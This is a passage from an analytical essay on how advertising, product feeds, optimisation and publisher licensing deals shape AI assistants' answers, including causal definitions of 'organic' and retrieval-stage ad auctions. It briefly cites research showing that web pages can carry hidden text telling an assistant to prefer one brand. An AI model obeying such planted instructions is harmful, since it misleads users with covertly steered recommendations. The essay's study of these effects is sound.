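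In the tier that Qiu and Mei call behavioural redirection, the intervention changes what the user or the assistant does next. They write the new situation as c′ and sum over the possible situations in the same way. For example, an assistant that books hotels might search Expedia instead of Booking.com, so hotels listed only on Booking.com can't appear. The final text can still be accurate and balanced. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out, are one of the few commercial examples.

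In the last tier, preference shaping, the user's preferences u become u′ over many conversations. A user who has seen one brand praised for months may start to ask for it by name, and an assistant that then recommends it is only doing what the user asked. Qiu and Mei admit that there is little direct evidence of companies doing this for commercial reasons. Because the formula holds u fixed, an auditor would have to record what users wanted before the intervention began and follow them for months afterwards.

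A promise that ads do not influence "answers" covers product mentions and framing fairly well. Redirection and changed preferences may show up only in what people do later, so a causal definition has to specify the outcome as well as the intervention.

### Six points or eighteen

A definition also has to specify the baseline. In another invented example, a shoe brand partners with an assistant's operator. The brand supplies a product feed, and a payment signal in the retrieval software raises its products' rank. The operator asks the assistant for running shoes 1,000 times under each of three conditions.

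| Condition | Answers that name the brand | Influence measured against it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in place | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | – |
| Payment signal removed, feed kept | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 6 percentage points |
| Whole feed removed, including the signal | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 18 percentage points |

The operator would probably prefer to report 6 points, because only the signal responds to money, and the feed's correct prices and sizes help the user whoever supplies them. A rival brand would cite 18 points. It has no partnership and therefore no feed, so it sees the whole arrangement as a commercial advantage. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about whether the other 12 points, which come from the feed's information, count as a commercial effect.

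The operator needs this many answers because assistants' answers vary so much. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 responses to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated the same request. With 1,000 answers per condition, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 100, the margin would be about 13 points, and the operator couldn't tell the effect of the payment signal from chance.

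Taking something out of the system can also be difficult. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats re-running a model without a piece of information as the reference standard for whether that piece influenced the answer. This works well for a suggestion in the user's message, which the experimenter can delete, but less well for a system prompt, a conversation's history or the output of a tool that an agent has already acted on, because removing any of these changes the task itself. Some pieces of information matter only in combination, so testing them one at a time would show no influence. For example, a payment signal might have no effect without a detailed feed to promote.

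### Why no baseline is neutral

Without the feed, the shoe brand still appears in 180 answers, and past marketing may account for some of those. This makes it hard to treat any one baseline as the uncommercial answer and everything above it as influence.

Language models learn about brands from text that companies have spent decades trying to fill with their names. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models recall things in proportion to how often those things appear in the training text. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while random choice would have picked it in about 67. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, since a careful shopper might also prefer the only name they recognised.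 The experiment also didn't test how models choose between two real brands.

The evidence on whether models favour popular brands is mixed. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) asked six models for recommendations by category alone and found very limited evidence that they do. The models often left out large, established brands, and for cordless drills and hiking jackets they tended towards expensive ones. Even where a model does favour a famous brand, *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) points out that such brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. A brand may be famous for its advertising or for its products, and the training text doesn't separate the two.

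Later training changes these preferences again. When Parikh told the models to name a running-shoe brand, they most often named Nike. When asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, they most often picked Brooks. The brand they picked most often differed from the brand they named most often in 26 of the 42 categories. In three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, Parikh traced the change mainly to a stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. That stage raised the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

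The pairs contained almost no brands. In one set of 260,000, Parikh's search found only three pairs in which the answer judged better put forward the brand in question. The same stage moved models from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce. Parikh suspects that these shifts come from the other AI models that judged the answers, but has only partial evidence for this, and all three open models came from one laboratory. Nobody had to pay for Brooks to gain on Nike, so using the finished model as the baseline, rather than the model before this stage, favors Brooks over Nike.

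Ranking products by a fixed rule instead of the model's tastes would not produce a neutral baseline either. Sorting by price favours discounters, sorting by number of reviews favours products that have been on sale for years, and sorting by delivery time favours large shops with many warehouses. Giving every brand an equal chance, the standard used in *Incumbent Advantage*, favours brands that shoppers have had no reason to buy. The sellers who benefit from a rule have a commercial interest in the operator choosing it. Qiu and Mei list neutral baselines as an open problem, and consider it "inherently ambiguous" whether a given slant is commercial framing or the model's own bias.

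### Naming one payment

"Organic" can still be a meaningful term, because a definition doesn't have to exclude all commercial influence. In Qiu and Mei's formula, ∅ stands for the same system without one intervention, not for a world without marketing. Similarly, a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, and neither group has to be in perfect health. An operator could define an organic answer as one that would have been the same if no merchant had paid the operator. The assistant's preference for Brooks would then be part of the baseline, however it arose.

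*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that any rule for labelling answers as commercial will miss some commercial answers and wrongly label some non-commercial ones, and that a broad rule would wrongly label far too many. It proposes requiring a label only where there is a clear signal, such as a marker that identifies content as sponsored.

A narrow definition leaves a lot out, including self-preferencing and the work of outside marketers, and whether readers would understand the word "organic" on its own so narrowly is a matter for consumer law. Its wording can also leave a gap. Altman promised not to accept money "to influence the answer". Read strictly, that doesn't cover money OpenAI accepts for another reason, such as a fee on purchases, even if the money changes what ChatGPT recommends. Defining "organic" by a payment's effect, not its purpose,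 would close this gap.

It would also settle the argument over the shoe brand, because the right baseline depends on what the brand paid for. If the operator accepts feeds for free and the brand paid only for a higher rank, the feed would still be there without the payment, and the influence is 6 points. If the brand had to pay for the operator to accept its feed, there would be no feed without the payment, and the influence is 18 points.

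## Can payment shape what the assistant retrieves?

Researchers have proposed designs for a payment signal like the one in the shoe example, in which a bid helps decide what the assistant reads before it writes. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no commercial system that had disclosed such an auction. Perplexity says on its help page that advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. But money also affects what assistants retrieve through routes that companies already use, most of which don't require paying the assistant's operator.

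### How a bid enters the ranking

A simple retrieval system converts the user's question into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of many stored passages. It usually measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system sorts the passages by this score and copies the top few into the model's input. Commercial systems also use many other signals, but they too must limit the number of passages because the model can process only a limited amount of text.

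Suppose the assistant that answers the parent's question reads only the three highest-scoring passages about telescopes. An independent review scores 0.90, an astronomy club's guide 0.85, an owners' forum 0.80 and a maker's product page 0.70, so the assistant doesn't read the product page. If the maker pays the operator to multiply its score by 1.2, the page rises to 0.84 and takes third place from the forum.

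On a search page, the forum would still have appeared in fourth place, but here the model never receives it. If owners there complained that the maker's tripod wobbles, the answer may leave that out, even though every sentence in the answer is true and nothing in it looks like an ad.

### An auction for a place in the answer

*LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds on an auction that Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the 2024 auction, each advertiser submits a short description of its product and a bid for a click. The system measures how similar each description is to the user's question, rescales the result to a positive number and multiplies it by the bid to get a score. The advertiser with the highest score wins. The system then puts the winner's description into the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer that includes the ad. The winner pays just enough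 per click to beat the runner-up, as in the earlier example of two shops bidding for a ChatGPT ad.

Here, though, the winning bidder gets a place in the model's input instead of a box below the answer. The bids stay outside the model. Sun and colleagues point out that language models are often insensitive to numbers, so an operator can't simply tell one to favour a $3 bidder over a $2 bidder in the right proportion.

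Four invented advertisers might compete over the parent's question as follows:

| Advertiser | Similarity to the question | Bid per click | Similarity × bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of professional telescopes | 0.9 | $3.00 | 2.70 |
| Maker of beginners' telescopes | 0.8 | $2.00 | 1.60 |
| Toy shop | 0.5 | $2.40 | 1.20 |
| Camera shop | 0.4 | $1.50 | 0.60 |

Under the 2024 design, the professional maker wins and pays 1.60 ÷ 0.9 = $1.78. It is a poor match for a ten-year-old with a budget of $200, but both makers' descriptions are about telescopes, and embeddings are better at matching topics than at applying conditions.

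LERA adds a second stage to fix this. First, a language model summarises what the user wants in a few keywords, and the system compares those with the descriptions. (The example assumes that the similarities stay the same.) Only the advertisers with the highest scores go through, in this case the two telescope makers. The system then gives a language model the original question and the two descriptions and asks which ad fits best, with "no ad" as a third option. It ignores any written reply and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option. Suppose these are 0.60 for the beginners' maker, 0.15 for the professional maker and 0.25 for no ad. The system multiplies each by the bid, and treats "no ad" as a bid of 1:

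- Beginners' maker: 0.60 × 2.00 = 1.20.
- Professional maker: 0.15 × 3.00 = 0.45.
- No ad: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

The beginners' maker wins and pays the lowest bid that would have got it through both stages. It needed to bid $1.50 (1.20 ÷ 0.8) to stay ahead of the toy shop in the first stage, but only $0.75 (0.45 ÷ 0.60) to beat the professional maker in the second, so it pays $1.50 for a click. Sun and colleagues prove that this rule, like a second-price auction, gives advertisers no reason to bid less than a click is worth, assuming they estimate correctly, on average, what a click will be worth once the model has written about their product.

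A high enough bid can still outweigh a poor fit. The professional maker would win with any bid above $8, because 0.15 × 8 = 1.20. A bid can also outweigh the model's preference for showing no ad. If the model gave "no ad" a probability of 0.6 and some ad 0.3, the ad would appear with any bid above $2. The result also depends on the currency unit, since entering bids in cents would turn a $2 bid into 200 and leave "no ad" almost no chance.

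Sun and colleagues call the model's probabilities "organic relevance scores". They mean relevance before bids are applied, so "organic" describes one input to a paid ranking. The text the user reads is not organic under the payment definition, but it would be under the position definition unless the operator marked off the sponsored part.

The operator knows which advertiser won, so it could label the sentence about the telescope, but the auction works the same way without a label. Such a label might cover too little. Sun and colleagues note that an inserted ad can change the tone, detail and length of the whole response. In their version for long answers, the system holds a new auction for each part, taking into account the text written so far, so an early ad can affect what the model writes next and which ads win later. The operator could measure the full effect by applying Qiu and Mei's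 causal formula to answers with and without the winner's description.

Sun and colleagues tested their design on 100 synthetic advertisers that a language model generated across eight product categories. Choosing by similarity alone produced the right ad in 56% or 63% of cases, depending on the embedding model. It was least accurate, at about 53%, when the user had ruled something out. Accuracy rose to 73% when a small language model scored all the advertisers without a shortlist. These figures don't measure whether users notice the ad or whether the rest of the answer gets worse. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, but nothing in the paper suggests that Alibaba runs such an auction.

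### Product feeds in ChatGPT

A merchant can also get products into the model's input without bidding, by supplying a product feed directly or through Shopify's catalogue. OpenAI's shopping page mentions no fee for direct feeds, and merchants on Shopify don't have to do anything.

Feeds seem to have become much more important in the summer of 2026. Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode*, published in September, found that nearly all of ChatGPT's product recommendations came from web search at the start of the year. On 10 July the share from feeds jumped from 8.26% to 61.54%, in data covering some 1.75 million shopping prompts. Around the same day, 450 of Profound's customers lost at least a third of their visibility in ChatGPT's shopping results, while 67 gained at least a third. The feeds also drew on a narrower range of merchants than web search did. Shopify's catalogue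 accounted for about 35% of retrieval from feeds, and Profound considers it the main way in for smaller shops.

Profound attributes the jump to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which came out on 9 July. The timing fits, but the model change also makes the effect of the feeds hard to isolate. A new model may recommend different products from the same sources, so some merchants might have lost visibility without any change in retrieval. An experiment would run the same questions on the same model with and without the feeds, which only OpenAI can easily do. The 517 merchants are also those whose visibility changed the most, and some merchants presumably see large swings in any week.

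Profound has a commercial interest too, since it sells brands tools for tracking and improving their visibility in AI answers. It warns that brands without an integrated feed will not be considered for 65% of product recommendations. This claim goes beyond the data, because a brand with no feed of its own might still appear through a retailer that stocks it. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

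None of this suggests that merchants paid OpenAI for a place in the results. If the feeds are free and the ranking ignores advertising, the results are organic by the payment definition. Money can still be involved indirectly, because shops pay Shopify for its software, which now comes with a place in ChatGPT's data. This is a little like paid inclusion, except that the fee goes to an intermediary, which sells inclusion as part of a much larger service. A small shop that runs its own website has to apply to OpenAI or hope that web search finds it.

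OpenAI also has its own reason to want feeds. In May 2026 it was preparing to let retailers generate ads automatically from the catalogues they had uploaded for ChatGPT's unpaid results, according to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*. The ads would look the same as before. OpenAI first asked new retailers for a sample of 100 products, and an advertising executive told Digiday that the system could take up to a million per advertiser.

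A few weeks earlier OpenAI had dropped Instant Checkout, and Digiday concluded that the company now hoped to earn money from retailers' advertising budgets instead of a share of sales. Because ads and unpaid results use the same catalogue, a retailer that prepares one for the unpaid results has already done most of the preparation needed to advertise. The shared catalogue doesn't show that buying ads improves a retailer's unpaid results, but it does give OpenAI a commercial interest in answers that rely on feeds.

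### Pages written for assistants

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) can influence which pages a model reads and what it repeats from them. A telescope maker might publish a page called "First telescopes for ten-year-olds", because a page that closely matches a likely question has a better chance of being among the few the model reads. The maker might then put its main claims in short, self-contained sentences, which a model can easily repeat.

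Brands have good reason to spend money on influencing what assistants retrieve. Qiu and Mei cite a 12-month analysis of 973 online shops in which visitors from unpaid ChatGPT links were more likely to buy, and brought in more revenue per visit, than visitors from paid social media. In Digiday's *Amazon's latest ad format offers a glimpse of advertising's agentic future*, Mike Feldman of the commerce agency Flywheel calls paid placement "the tax you have to pay for messing up on the organic side". Marketers like Feldman see "organic" visibility as something a brand works for, as it was in web search.

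Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), which found that optimisation can make selected sources more visible in generated answers. They also cite several groups, including Nestaas and colleagues (2024), who showed that people can manipulate a model's output through prompts or content. For instance, a page could contain text telling the assistant to prefer one brand.

More recently, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that choose products for a user. The agents' choices depended partly on a product's position in the list, and they favoured products that the platform had endorsed. Sellers could also gain market share by changing their descriptions. Qiu and Mei regard the evidence on these agents as fragmentary and as showing what is feasible. It doesn't establish how much of what people now read in assistants' answers is due to optimisation. If every telescope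 maker hired a consultant, the gains might largely cancel out, because the makers would be competing for the same few recommendations.

### Sponsored articles and affiliate reviews

A brand can also pay somebody else to publish the page. Suppose a telescope maker pays a magazine for an article about stargazing with children, and the magazine prints "Sponsored" at the top. Retrieval systems commonly split a page into passages and store each one separately. The passage that best matches the parent's question may come from the middle of the article, where the magazine calls the maker's telescope ideal for beginners without repeating the label. The assistant could repeat the recommendation and cite the magazine, and the parent would reasonably take it for the magazine's own opinion.

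Affiliate reviewers earn a commission when a reader follows their link and buys, so they have a reason to prefer products that pay one. If an assistant repeats a reviewer's verdict without the link, the reviewer may earn nothing from the user, but any bias in the verdict remains.

OpenAI's shopping page shows how opinions like these could end up in ChatGPT's own presentation. ChatGPT's review summaries draw on public websites, and OpenAI does not verify the reviews. The "Budget-friendly" label may mean only that reviewers often mention good value. If many of those reviewers earn commissions on the product, their praise could produce the label. The page has no information on how often this happens, if it happens at all.

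In both cases the operator can truthfully say that nobody paid it for the answer. The answer is organic by the payment definition, although it repeats content that somebody paid for. Whether it is organic by the causal definition depends on which payment the operator tests. Removing payments to the operator would not change the answer, but removing the maker's payment to the magazine would remove the article. Contracts with news publishers differ from both cases because the operator pays the publisher.

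Operators could partly address this by storing a page's "Sponsored" label with every passage taken from it, so that the model receives the label too. That wouldn't help when the publisher hadn't labelled the page, or when an independent blogger had repeated a sponsored article's claims without being paid.

### Amazon's Conversational Briefs

Amazon lets advertisers supply material for its shopping assistant's conversations, and in this case it does get paid. The conversations begin with sponsored prompts, which Amazon made generally available in the United States in March 2026. According to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), these prompts can appear in shopping results and on product pages. Clicking one may produce a reply on the same page or open a chat with Rufus, then Amazon's shopping assistant. In May, Amazon merged Rufus into a new assistant,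 Alexa for Shopping.

At its unBoxed conference later in the year, Amazon introduced a longer format called Branded Conversations. AdExchanger's *Amazon Gets Conversational With New Agentic Ad Formats And Brand Controls* describes a demonstration where someone searches for "coffee maker" and sees the prompt "Help me decide". Amazon writes the prompt and labels it as sponsored. Clicking it opens a chat in the brand's colours and fonts, with suggested follow-ups such as "works with capsules". The chat often quickly narrows the choice to the sponsored product.

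In a Conversational Brief, an advertiser tells Amazon's AI what it would like the chat to draw on. The advertiser can describe its products, their features and their uses in its own words, and list products that people often buy together, but it can't choose which customer reviews the AI brings up. Amjad Jbara, a director of applied science at Amazon Ads, told AdExchanger that Amazon "will give feedback" to advertisers who supply false information or break its guidelines. AdExchanger gives no price for the brief, but the advertiser pays for the advertising that leads to the conversation.

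A later AdExchanger newsletter described the briefs as a way for brands to pay to affect "relevant AI search outputs". That is broader than what Jbara described in the interview, where the briefs inform Branded Conversations that shoppers enter by clicking a labelled ad. Nothing in the interview shows that a brief changes Alexa's replies to shoppers who never click such an ad.

In both Amazon's design and OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, the advertiser supplies material for a chat that begins with a click on an ad. The label on Amazon's first prompt shows that the whole conversation is paid for, but a shopper several replies in may have to rely on the brand's colours and fonts as a reminder. Tinuiti, an advertising agency, reports that Amazon automatically opted existing Sponsored Brands campaigns into Branded Conversations, and that it was still unclear how much control advertisers would have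 over the prompts.

Another product from the same conference may have more effect on unpaid answers. Advertisers can pay Amazon to show ads that ask recent buyers to review a product with fewer than 1,000 reviews. They pay for each click, whether or not the buyer writes a review, and they can't offer samples or discounts in exchange for one. Amazon's AI uses reviews to make recommendations, so a coffee maker that gained 800 honest reviews this way might appear more often in answers with no sponsored label. The reviewers would be unpaid, but the brand would have paid Amazon to collect their reviews, so the extra recommendations would not be organic by the causal definition.

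Amazon also puts ads among its assistant's suggestions. In November it began letting some US customers shop by text message. When Alexa texts back a few options, one of them can be a Sponsored Product, according to Digiday's *Amazon's shopping agent now takes orders by text*. Amazon isn't charging for these placements yet. Purchases that the agent completes by itself carry no ads.

### Do feeds and optimisation improve answers?

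Operators and merchants can reply that assistants need commercial information, because a feed can show today's price when a web page may still show last month's. OpenAI makes this argument for direct feeds and for Shopify's catalogue, much as Google did in 2012 for its paid shopping results. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI gives no measurements to support it on its shopping page and warns there that changes in a merchant's prices can take time to appear.

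Accurate listings also don't guarantee a good selection. Suppose ten telescopes under $200 would suit the child. Web search finds nine of them but gets three prices wrong. The feeds have correct prices but contain only four of the telescopes, so an answer based on them would leave out six, perhaps including the best one. Profound found that feeds draw on a narrower range of merchants, which makes this a realistic concern, although a few large merchants may together stock most of what people want.

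Whether optimising a page helps the buyer depends largely on what changed. Adding the telescope's weight and tripod height helps both the assistant and the parent, while hidden instructions to prefer the telescope help only the maker. Much marketing lies in between, such as a new description that adds no facts but suits the way the model chooses. Allouah and colleagues found that sellers can shift market share through descriptions alone, so a gain may not reflect better information.

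An operator could check how much of a feed's advantage comes from its facts by entering the same kinds of verified prices, stock and specifications by hand for some merchants without feeds, then running the questions again. If those merchants then appeared about as often as similar merchants with feeds, the facts would explain the difference. If they still appeared less often, the retrieval software would be favouring merchants for having a feed. Even then, a small preference might be fair, because a merchant that updates its stock every hour is less likely to send the parent to a telescope that has sold out.

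## Do publisher licensing deals affect which sources are used?

When an assistant recommends a telescope based on a magazine's review, the assistant's company may be paying the magazine under a licensing deal. Unlike an advertiser, the magazine receives the money, so a "paid content" label would wrongly suggest to readers that it had bought its place in the answer. The deal could still change the answer if the company favours sources it has paid for or can access them more easily.

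### What the deals contain

Axel Springer, which owned Politico, Business Insider and the German titles Bild and Welt, signed a contract with OpenAI in 2023. The contract let OpenAI train its models on the publisher's articles and use them to make ChatGPT's responses more accurate, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT would summarise the publisher's stories, including some that normally required a subscription, according to Reuters' *Global news publisher Axel Springer partners with OpenAI in landmark deal* (2023).

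Later contracts have moved away from explicit language about training and towards use in search, according to Digiday. The Guardian's deal pays it for short summaries and extracts that appear in ChatGPT with credit (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the total number of content deals, including music, at about 280 by April 2026. It says OpenAI's contract with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth more than $250 million.

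How an AI company pays publishers affects its incentive to use their articles. Under a fixed fee, using a licensed article again costs nothing extra and carries less legal risk than using one from a publisher that might sue. The company therefore has a reason to favor its partners' articles even if it never promised them prominence. If it pays per view, it has a reason to show those articles less. Business Insider's union wrote to management that OpenAI "may be downplaying rather than elevating our works", according to Nieman Lab.

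### The Preferred Publisher Program

In 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a pitch deck for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* summarises Adweek's report. OpenAI offered selected publishers money based on the number of views, and more prominent display in ChatGPT, in return for their current articles and archives. The display options were links that open on hover, links within the text, and quotations in the answer.

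These options concern how a source appears once ChatGPT uses it. As The Decoder describes the deck, OpenAI did not promise to choose a partner's article over a rival's. But selection and presentation are hard to separate in a generated answer, because adding a quotation from Le Monde changes the answer's content. OpenAI told Adweek that the leaked deck was outdated and contained "a number of mischaracterizations". The Decoder doesn't report which parts OpenAI disputed.

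At least some partners did get extra prominence. Press Gazette later described large feature boxes that ChatGPT displayed for certain prompts and attributed the added visibility and traffic to the OpenAI deals.

OpenAI's current help page, *Publishers and Developers*, says that "any public website can appear in ChatGPT search", and that a site must allow OpenAI's crawler before ChatGPT can summarise it. An OpenAI spokesperson told City AM that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources relevant to the question". Neither statement rules out a preference for licensing partners, since a site can be eligible to appear and still rank below them.

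Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice-president of media partnerships, said in June 2026 that OpenAI wanted relationships with "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in a priority market before launching search there (Tobitt, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*, 2026). Shetty was explaining how OpenAI picks partners, and did not say whether ChatGPT then ranks them higher.

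### The Guardian and the BBC

The best-known evidence comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. In October and November 2025, with personalisation turned off, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 100 news questions written by Anthropic's Claude. It analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions.

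IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, in 58% of its answers. ChatGPT never used the BBC, which is Britain's most popular news source and blocks OpenAI's crawlers. IPPR asked whether financial relationships were shaping the answers, but its figures cast doubt on whether these relationships explain most of the pattern.

In IPPR's test, a licensing deal was neither necessary for a publisher to have a high share nor enough to produce one. Gemini used the Guardian in 53% of its answers, almost as often as ChatGPT did, even though the test took place before Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025. The Sun appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers, although its owner, News Corp, is also an OpenAI partner.

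Blocking had a much clearer effect. Publishers could keep their articles out of Gemini without losing their place in Google's search results, but they couldn't do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC was missing from Gemini but appeared in 52.5% of AI Overviews. Both products belong to Google, so the BBC's popularity can't account for the gap. The BBC also blocked Perplexity's crawlers, yet Perplexity used it in 36% of answers. Perplexity says it respects such blocks but also works with outside crawling companies.

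When a source as large as the BBC disappears, other outlets take its place. Some of the Guardian's prominence in ChatGPT may come from the BBC's absence, and that part would remain even if the Guardian had no licensing deal.

A few outlets also normally dominate news citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. The companies' models cited different outlets, but in each case a small number received most of the news citations.

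### Comparing ChatGPT with itself and with its rivals

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a German study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, compared answers to news questions from ChatGPT's website with those from its API, the interface that programmers use. The study collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks, according to The Decoder. Welt and Bild, both Axel Springer titles, made up about 13% of the references on the website and 2% in the API. Welt was the top source on the website but ranked 61st in the API.

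Welt was equally popular on both routes, so something in OpenAI's systems caused the difference. The website favoured mainstream outlets in general, so the cause needn't have been a preference for partners. Public broadcasters' share of sources was nearly three times as high on the website (34.6%) as in the API (12.2%). Axel Springer's share was more than six times as high, so the shift towards mainstream outlets may not explain all of its gain.

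OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) compared ChatGPT with six other AI search products by matching 129.3 million citations from June 2026 to 91 licensing deals. Among news pages that ChatGPT cited at least once, those from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity showed no such advantage for their own companies' partners.

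Large publishers are more likely both to get deals and to get cited, so a raw gap of 48% is weak evidence that the deals affect citations. It is more useful to compare how different products cite publishers that signed only with OpenAI. On ChatGPT, their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed pages, compared with 45% more on the other products. ChatGPT therefore cited them about 46% more than their popularity on other products would predict (2.12 ÷ 1.45 = 1.46).

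This is the strongest evidence that a deal with OpenAI is associated with more citations, but it doesn't establish that the deal caused them. OpenAI chose partners it considered good, in markets where people already used ChatGPT heavily, so ChatGPT may have cited these publishers unusually often before they signed. The averages also leave out pages with no citations. OtterlyAI sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers and PressRanger sells software for pitching journalists, so both profit from publicists' interest in the subject. Both companies describe the result as an association.

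### OpenAI's own search index

In June 2026 the search marketer Suganthan Mohanadasan examined the data that ChatGPT sent to one paid account. A hidden label showed where each search result came from, and results labelled "labrador" came mainly from established publishers such as Reuters and the Guardian. In *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan concluded that this looked like a tier for licensed publishers, but withdrew the claim in *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* after a reader with a free account in Italy found the same label on small Italian sites.

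The consultancy RESONEO tested whether licensing deals affect which sources are used, based on 1,249 answers collected in July. Its report, *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), identifies labrador as OpenAI's own search index. In that index, entries from hundreds of outlets without a deal had the same format, length and freshness as entries from OpenAI's partners. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that RESONEO found no difference in how the index served licensed and unlicensed sites.

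RESONEO compared only what the model receives about a page after the index has returned it. It didn't test whether the index returns partners' pages more often for the same question, or whether ChatGPT is more likely to cite them. An index could treat every page it returns identically and still return the Guardian's first. So RESONEO's result and the citation gap that OtterlyAI and PressRanger found can both be right.

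RESONEO found signs that contracts affect how ChatGPT handles some partners. ChatGPT's instructions limit how much it may paraphrase from one source, normally to 200 words. For 11 sites, all known licensees, the limit was 100 words. RESONEO thinks this reflects a contract clause. If so, the deal reduces how much of the partner's article reaches the user. A third group, including the Guardian, had a limit of 25 words. This group included publishers with and without deals, and RESONEO couldn't explain the limit.

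Partners can also send articles straight to OpenAI, so ChatGPT can use them before any crawler has visited the page, according to Jérôme Salomon of the search software company Oncrawl, who worked with RESONEO. In the first minutes of a breaking story, a partner's report might be the only one in the index. RESONEO also found that Reuters was the news site served most often in the ChatGPT app, yet ten requests through the API returned nothing from it. A direct feed that supplies only the app would explain this, and a similar arrangement might account for some of the gap in Axel Springer's figures.

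A licensing deal doesn't guarantee that a source will be used. OpenAI has a content agreement with Reddit, but according to Willison (2026), the tracking firm Promptwatch reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit in its searches. Publishers without deals are also used regularly. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four companies' models about 140 Canadian articles, with web search switched on. No Canadian news organisation had a comparable licensing deal, but 52% of the responses linked to at least one Canadian news site. Because the questions were about Canadian stories, this shows only that unlicensed publishers can be used, not that they compete on equal terms.

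### How to separate the causes

A licensed newspaper may be prominent because the software ranks partners higher, a direct feed makes its articles easier to reach, its rivals block crawlers, or it is popular and good. OpenAI could measure the effect of each factor by asking the same questions repeatedly and changing one condition at a time.

Suppose the newspaper appears in 50% of answers. OpenAI first removes any ranking signal connected to the contract, and the share doesn't change, so there was no ranking preference. It then replaces the direct feed with ordinary crawling, and the share falls to 42%. Finally, it gets permission to add articles from rivals that had blocked OpenAI, and the share falls to 30%. The feed therefore accounts for 8 percentage points and the missing rivals for 12. The remaining 30% reflects the newspaper's popularity and quality, as far as the software can judge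 them. Making these changes in a different order might divide the points differently, because a fast feed helps more when there are few competitors.

Outsiders can't change these conditions, but they can study what happens when publishers do. They could record a newspaper's share of citations before and after it signs with OpenAI, and compare the change with the change for similar newspapers that don't sign. Tracking the same newspapers on an assistant with no deal would help rule out a general rise in popularity. Blocking is easier to study because OpenAI tells site owners that its search system takes about 24 hours to adjust when they change their crawler permissions. If a publisher lifted its block without signing a deal, researchers could measure the effect of ordinary access within days.

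### Is an answer based on a licensed source organic?

If "organic" is defined by position, any text outside an ad unit is organic. A feature box for a partner's article is a separate unit on the page, like an ad, but the publisher hasn't bought an ad.

The answer also looks organic if the test is payment, because nobody paid the AI company. The exception would be a publisher that accepted a lower licensing fee in exchange for prominence. Suppose a magazine could get $12 million for its articles alone but settles for $10 million because the contract also guarantees the magazine placement in feature boxes. It has in effect spent $2 million on prominence, even though all the cash went from the AI company to the magazine. Since most contracts are private, readers can't tell whether any publisher has made such a trade.

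Under the purpose definition, whether a source is organic depends on why the operator uses it. Choosing a partner's article because it is reliable serves the user, but choosing it to reward the partner does not. Choosing it to avoid a lawsuit is harder to classify, because this protects the operator but also respects the wishes of publishers that haven't agreed to the use of their work.

Judged by cause, the answer is not organic with respect to the contract if a ranking preference or the direct feed changed it, even if the feed made it better. The share that a newspaper gains from the BBC's absence is organic by the same test, because the BBC would block crawlers even if the newspaper had no contract. But if a rival blocks crawlers to press for its own licensing fee, its absence is a commercial effect under a test that covers the whole licensing market.

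The question matters for shopping as well as news. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that 58.8% of citations to licensed publishers went to lists of best products, buying guides and reviews, and only 5.1% to dated news articles. If a deal leads ChatGPT to use a magazine's telescope guide more often, any bias in the guide from affiliate commissions also has more influence on ChatGPT's answers. This can happen even though the shops paid OpenAI nothing, because the magazine receives money from both OpenAI and the shops.

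## Can commercial influence enter through training data or instructions?

Commercial interests can influence an assistant through the material it reads, such as product feeds, web pages and licensed articles. They can also act on the model itself, through the operator's instructions, the software that picks each word, or the training that set the model's weights. Researchers have changed or measured what models recommend at all three of these points. There is much less evidence that companies sell influence at these points, and probably nobody paid for many of the brand preferences found in models.

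### Telling the model to favour a sponsor

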